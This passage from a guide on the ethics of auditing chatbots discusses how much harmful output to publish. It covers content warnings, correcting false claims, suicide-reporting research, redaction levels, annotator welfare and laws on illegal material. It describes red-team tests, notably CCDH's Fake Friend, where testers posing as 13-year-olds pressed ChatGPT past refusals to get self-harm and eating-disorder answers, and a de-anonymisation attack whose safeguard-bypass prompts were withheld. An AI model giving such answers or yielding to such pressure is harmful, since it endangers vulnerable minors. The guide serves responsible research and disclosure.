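The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, asks similar questions during peer review. On the ACL Rolling Review checklist, authors state whether they checked their data for offensive content, discussed the risks of their work and warned annotators about disturbing material. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. Since 2025, ACL conferences have published the completed checklists with accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers can request an in-depth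 ethics review if annotators had to read potentially traumatising text. The NeurIPS checklist also covers safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) records that USENIX Security required every 2026 submission to include an ethics analysis based on who might benefit or suffer from the research. For 2027, the organisers strongly encourage an ethics appendix but no longer require one, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). They can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. In the 2026 paper template for ACM CCS, another large security conference, the organisers describe ethics board approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that research was ethical.

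Kohno and Acar (2026) reviewed all 1,154 papers published at four leading security conferences in 2024. Authors commonly reported getting board approval, protecting human subjects and notifying companies, but seldom weighed harms against benefits, which is the hardest part of the analysis. A team considering whether to print a dangerous answer has to weigh them even if it has board approval.

### How readers respond to warnings

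Experiments provide little evidence that content warnings protect readers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) combines the results of 12 studies. Most of them randomly assigned participants to see a warning or no warning in a single session, according to the National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* lists the findings:

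- In five studies, people who saw a warning were more anxious before they viewed the material.
- In nine studies, warnings made no difference to their distress afterwards.
- In five studies, people viewed the material at about the same rate with or without a warning.
- In three studies, warnings did not affect comprehension.

Warnings don't seem to help the people most likely to need them either. In *Helping or Harming?*, researchers randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read literary passages with or without warnings. They found no evidence that the warnings helped, even among those who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder.

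*Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for seven days. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, mainly out of curiosity. This figure does not show how many would have looked without a warning.

These findings may not fully apply to research reports. Someone who volunteered for an experiment may feel obliged to continue, whereas a reader can easily skip a page. On the other hand, a person in crisis who is searching for a method of self-harm could use a warning to find one. Kirk and colleagues knew of the doubts about warnings but thought the benefits of telling readers what to expect probably outweighed the risks. A warning is worth including because it gives readers a choice, but it doesn't make a dangerous passage safe to print.

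### Repeating false claims

People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand, who showed people real examples of fake news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once before made it seem more accurate, even a week later and even when it was labelled as disputed. Earlier exposure had no such effect on extremely implausible statements.

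A full correction seems to work better than a label. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reported three experiments, with 1,718 total participants, on correcting false claims that people had not heard before. A week later, participants who had read a claim together with its correction did not hold stronger misconceptions than those who had seen neither. This is reassuring for auditors, because a false claim made up by a chatbot may be new to every reader.

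A team can therefore usually print a false medical claim if it explains the error in the same paragraph. A correction in an appendix is much less useful, since a journalist may copy the quotation without it. The experiments also used short, controlled texts, whereas a search engine or chatbot may later reproduce the claim without the correction. A false accusation against a private person needs stricter treatment because even a corrected version links the person's name to the alleged crime.

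### Media coverage of suicide

Research on suicide coverage measures deaths rather than beliefs or momentary distress. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after coverage of a celebrity's suicide (14 studies, 95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the coverage described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (11 studies, 95% confidence interval 18% to 44%). Five studies of general reporting about suicide found no clear effect.

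These studies are observational, so other events may explain part of the rise. They also concern real deaths of famous people and stories that reached millions, whereas a research paper about an invented 13-year-old involves no celebrity or death and has far fewer readers. But a chatbot's answer can be more detailed than a news report and may address the reader's own age and situation. Newspapers may also quote it to a much larger audience.

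No comparable study has measured the effect of printing chatbot answers about suicide. Until one does, a team has good reason to follow the World Health Organization's advice to journalists, which includes not describing the method or giving details of suicide notes. Leaving out the method rarely weakens a finding about a chatbot, because readers can understand that it "named a lethal method and an amount" without being told which method or how much.

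### Matching the level to the harm

The table gives the most revealing form that a team could usually justify for each kind of output.

| Kind of output | In the publication | In the restricted file |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and insults | Masked quotation | Exact words |
| False claims | Short quotation with the correction beside it | Full answer and the evidence against it |
| Self-harm content | Paraphrase without method, amount or place; details of where to find help | Transcript |
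| Dangerous instructions | Category, count and an expert's view of how usable they are | Transcript, if the law allows the team to keep it |
| Private facts | Category, such as "correct home address of a private person" | Redacted transcript |
| Material illegal to create or hold | The fact that the team stopped the test | Nothing, unless a lawyer or the police advise otherwise |

If an answer fits more than one row, the team should follow the strictest one. Masking is particularly unreliable for dangerous instructions, because the order of the steps alone may be useful and a reader could ask another chatbot to fill in the blanks. Nozza and Hovy also point out that text on the open web can become training data. A dangerous answer printed as evidence could therefore help a later model produce a similar one.

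### What the Center for Countering Digital Hate published

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports a two-part test of ChatGPT. The campaigners first used free accounts to talk to the chatbot as invented 13-year-olds, spending up to two hours as each one, following up its suggestions and pressing it when it refused. They then sent the same 60 prompts to the API 20 times each. They rated an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. By this standard, 638 of the 1,200 API answers (53%) were harmful.

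The rate was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 66% for eating disorders and 50% for substance abuse. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) give only the 44% figure. It suits their subject, but they do not explain that it covers only one of three themes. They also link it to the invented girl's profile, although it comes from the API test.

In the campaigners' detailed counts, all 638 harmful answers received through the API, 53% of the total, came from only 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 prompts received harmful answers in 89% of 720 attempts, while the other 24 received none in 480. ChatGPT's failures were therefore highly predictable from the prompt. Because repeated answers to the same prompt were so alike in this respect, the test is closer in size to a sample of 60 prompts than one of 1,200 answers, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage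 points rather than 3.

In the account conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. The campaigners suggest that hidden settings may make the app more compliant than the API. But their testers also pressed the chatbot and held long conversations in the app, which could explain the difference just as well.

The campaigners published all 60 prompts and long extracts from the answers, including goodbye letters in the voice of a suicidal child. One letter appears in the introduction, two pages after a content warning and a list of helplines. The extracts have blank spaces where drug names, doses and the steps of a suicide plan would have been, apparently because the campaigners removed them.

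The campaigners redacted the chatbot's answers unevenly. They removed the drug names from one answer about appetite suppressants but named two of the drugs in their own text. They removed the meals from an extreme diet but kept its daily calorie limits, and they printed advice on hiding disordered eating in full. They also included the phrases that got the chatbot past its refusals. A final reader with a list of everything the team meant to remove could have caught the drug names. The team probably left the rest in deliberately, which is harder to defend than an oversight.

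Reporting that ChatGPT would write such a letter doesn't require printing one, although the letters have emotional force and the campaigners wanted to persuade parents and legislators. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's own web summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), lists the types of harmful answer and how quickly each appeared, but doesn't reproduce the answers.

The campaigners also let Associated Press journalists review more than three hours of the conversations, and PBS published the journalists' report. Readers therefore do not have to rely solely on the campaigners' word for what ChatGPT wrote. A similar review could have supported a report with fewer extracts.

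Academic teams have differed in how much they publish. Lyu and colleagues kept both their prompts and the harmful answers private, whereas Clark quoted short passages and added two transcripts as appendices.

### Whether withholding hides weak evidence

Withholding a chatbot's harmful answers can protect vulnerable readers, but it can also hide weak research. A team could describe an answer as "encouraged self-harm" when the chatbot had listed helplines and added one clumsy sentence. If the team also withholds the prompts, readers can't repeat the test or tell whether the questions were leading.

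*Fake Friend* shows the value of publishing prompts. Readers can see that its 60 prompts range from requests for lethal methods to a fairly innocent question about food and stress, and can decide how much an average over all of them means. They can also apply Zuromski and colleagues' criticism that most tests of how chatbots respond to suicide risk use single messages written by researchers, whereas young people often hint at their distress or reveal it gradually.

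Security researchers increasingly expect openness. In an earlier version of its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX Security threatened to reject papers whose authors did not share their data and code. For 2027, the conference still requires authors to describe their materials and account for any they cannot provide. It accepts that some materials could help attackers or harm the people studied, but wants authors to show even these to reviewers in confidence where possible, which at least lets someone outside the team look at the evidence.

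Li explains the opposite choice in the study that linked interviews released by Anthropic to their speakers. Li published an outline of the method, the success rate and the cost, but withheld the detailed prompts, the code and the techniques for getting round the models' safeguards. Li thought publishing the outline added little risk because anyone with ordinary AI tools could discover the attack. The outline also warned others who might release similar interviews. The withheld details would mainly have made it easier to repeat the attack on people whose interviews were still online.

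These reasons are in some tension. If the attack is so easy to discover, withholding the prompts can't delay a determined attacker for long. It can still stop a curious reader who would paste in a ready-made prompt but wouldn't bother to write one. Li sent Anthropic some of the matches to verify. That was a useful check, though Anthropic had an interest in the result and readers still have to trust Li's judgement of the other matches.

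A controlled archive offers stronger evidence. The team deposits its prompts, transcripts and scores with a university library or data archive, which lets qualified researchers read them under agreed conditions. The archive should decide who gets access, because a team that controlled access could exclude its critics. An archive is especially valuable for chatbot research because the product may change. A later team may then be unable to get the same answers even with every prompt, which would leave the original transcripts as the only evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

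Independent raters can check the scores before publication. They should see harmful and harmless answers mixed together, without the team's labels, which might influence them. *Fake Friend* reports that a second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but it does not report how often the raters disagreed. Clark reports no second rater, but readers can compare some of his counts with his quotations and transcripts, which makes the counts easier to trust.

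A team can also delay publishing details until the provider has fixed the fault, as security researchers do. Delay works well for a prompt that exploits one specific fault, but a general tendency to give bad diet advice may have no clear repair date. Even after the provider fixes its chatbot, the same prompt may work on other companies' chatbots, or on downloaded models that their makers can't update. Some answers, such as instructions for making a poison, also remain dangerous to publish after the chatbot has stopped giving them.

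A reasonable default is to publish ordinary prompts, scoring rules and counts, and to archive harmful answers and any prompts designed to defeat safeguards. A team that withholds more should explain which category of risk justifies it.

### Looking after the people who read the answers

Researchers and annotators see the material that the team removes from the publication. In its coverage of *Fake Friend*, PBS reported that the organisation's head, Imran Ahmed, was distressed when he read the goodbye letters, although he knew the child was invented.

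Kirk and colleagues recommend that a research team explain the likely content before anyone agrees to take part, and include at least one member with experience of similar work. During the project, the team should meet regularly and offer both a private and an anonymous way to raise problems. Programmers can build and test software with harmless dummy text. The team should provide counselling, through a university or employer if it cannot afford its own, and everyone should discuss the experience when the work ends. This advice draws mainly on research about content moderators and journalists, and Kirk and colleagues did not measure how well it works for people who label text.

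The surest way to protect annotators is to have each of them read less. In the study of 1,000 answers, if two annotators both read a shared random sample of 200 and split the other 800, each would read 600 answers instead of 1,000. The team could still calculate their agreement from the shared sample, but most answers would have only one score. The team could ask for a second score on any answer that the first annotator rated as severe. It could also mix the personas so that nobody spends a whole day on answers to the 15-year-old.

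Publication can also expose researchers to harassment. Kirk and colleagues describe a paper on gender bias that led to misogynistic attacks on its lead author. After another paper, on online misogyny, people published the researchers' personal information, complained to their funders and sent information requests meant to waste their time. Researchers can warn their employer before publication, remove private contact details from the web and decline interviews that seem likely to provoke abuse. Annotators should be able to choose whether the paper names them.

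### Material that is illegal to create or hold

Child sexual abuse material needs separate rules because a tester can commit a crime by producing or keeping it, even if nobody else sees it. Kirk and colleagues note that such material probably requires more safeguards than their guidance provides.

US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. It has no general exception for research. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might help a tester who received an image unexpectedly, but not one who set out to produce it. A provider's promise not to sue researchers doesn't protect them from prosecution, because a company can't waive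 criminal law.

Making child sexual abuse images, including realistic AI-generated ones, is a crime in the United Kingdom. This made it difficult even for AI developers and child-protection groups to check whether a model could produce them. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise developers and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, to carry out these tests. A university team or newspaper would need its own authorisation to rely on the scheme.

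Text can also be illegal, depending on the country. The US federal offences described above concern images, although obscenity law may apply to writing. Canada's definition includes some written material, though the law provides a defence for legitimate scientific work that poses no undue risk to children. Auditors should get local legal advice before using a teenage persona on a companion chatbot, because the chatbot may make the conversation sexual without being asked.

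A team without specific legal authority should never try to elicit this material. It can turn off image generation where the product allows it, and agree in advance to end any conversation that becomes sexual while the persona is a minor. A limited test might check whether a companion app refuses romantic role-play with a user who says they are 13, and end after the first reply. If illegal material appears anyway, the tester should stop, avoid screenshots or sending copies to colleagues, and contact a lawyer and the appropriate hotline. Automatic collection software needs particular care because it may save a file before anyone sees it.

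The law can also restrict dangerous instructions. In the UK, it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, though academic research and journalism can count as a reasonable excuse. A team whose audit covers weapons or explosives should obtain legal advice and record its research purpose before sending the first prompt.
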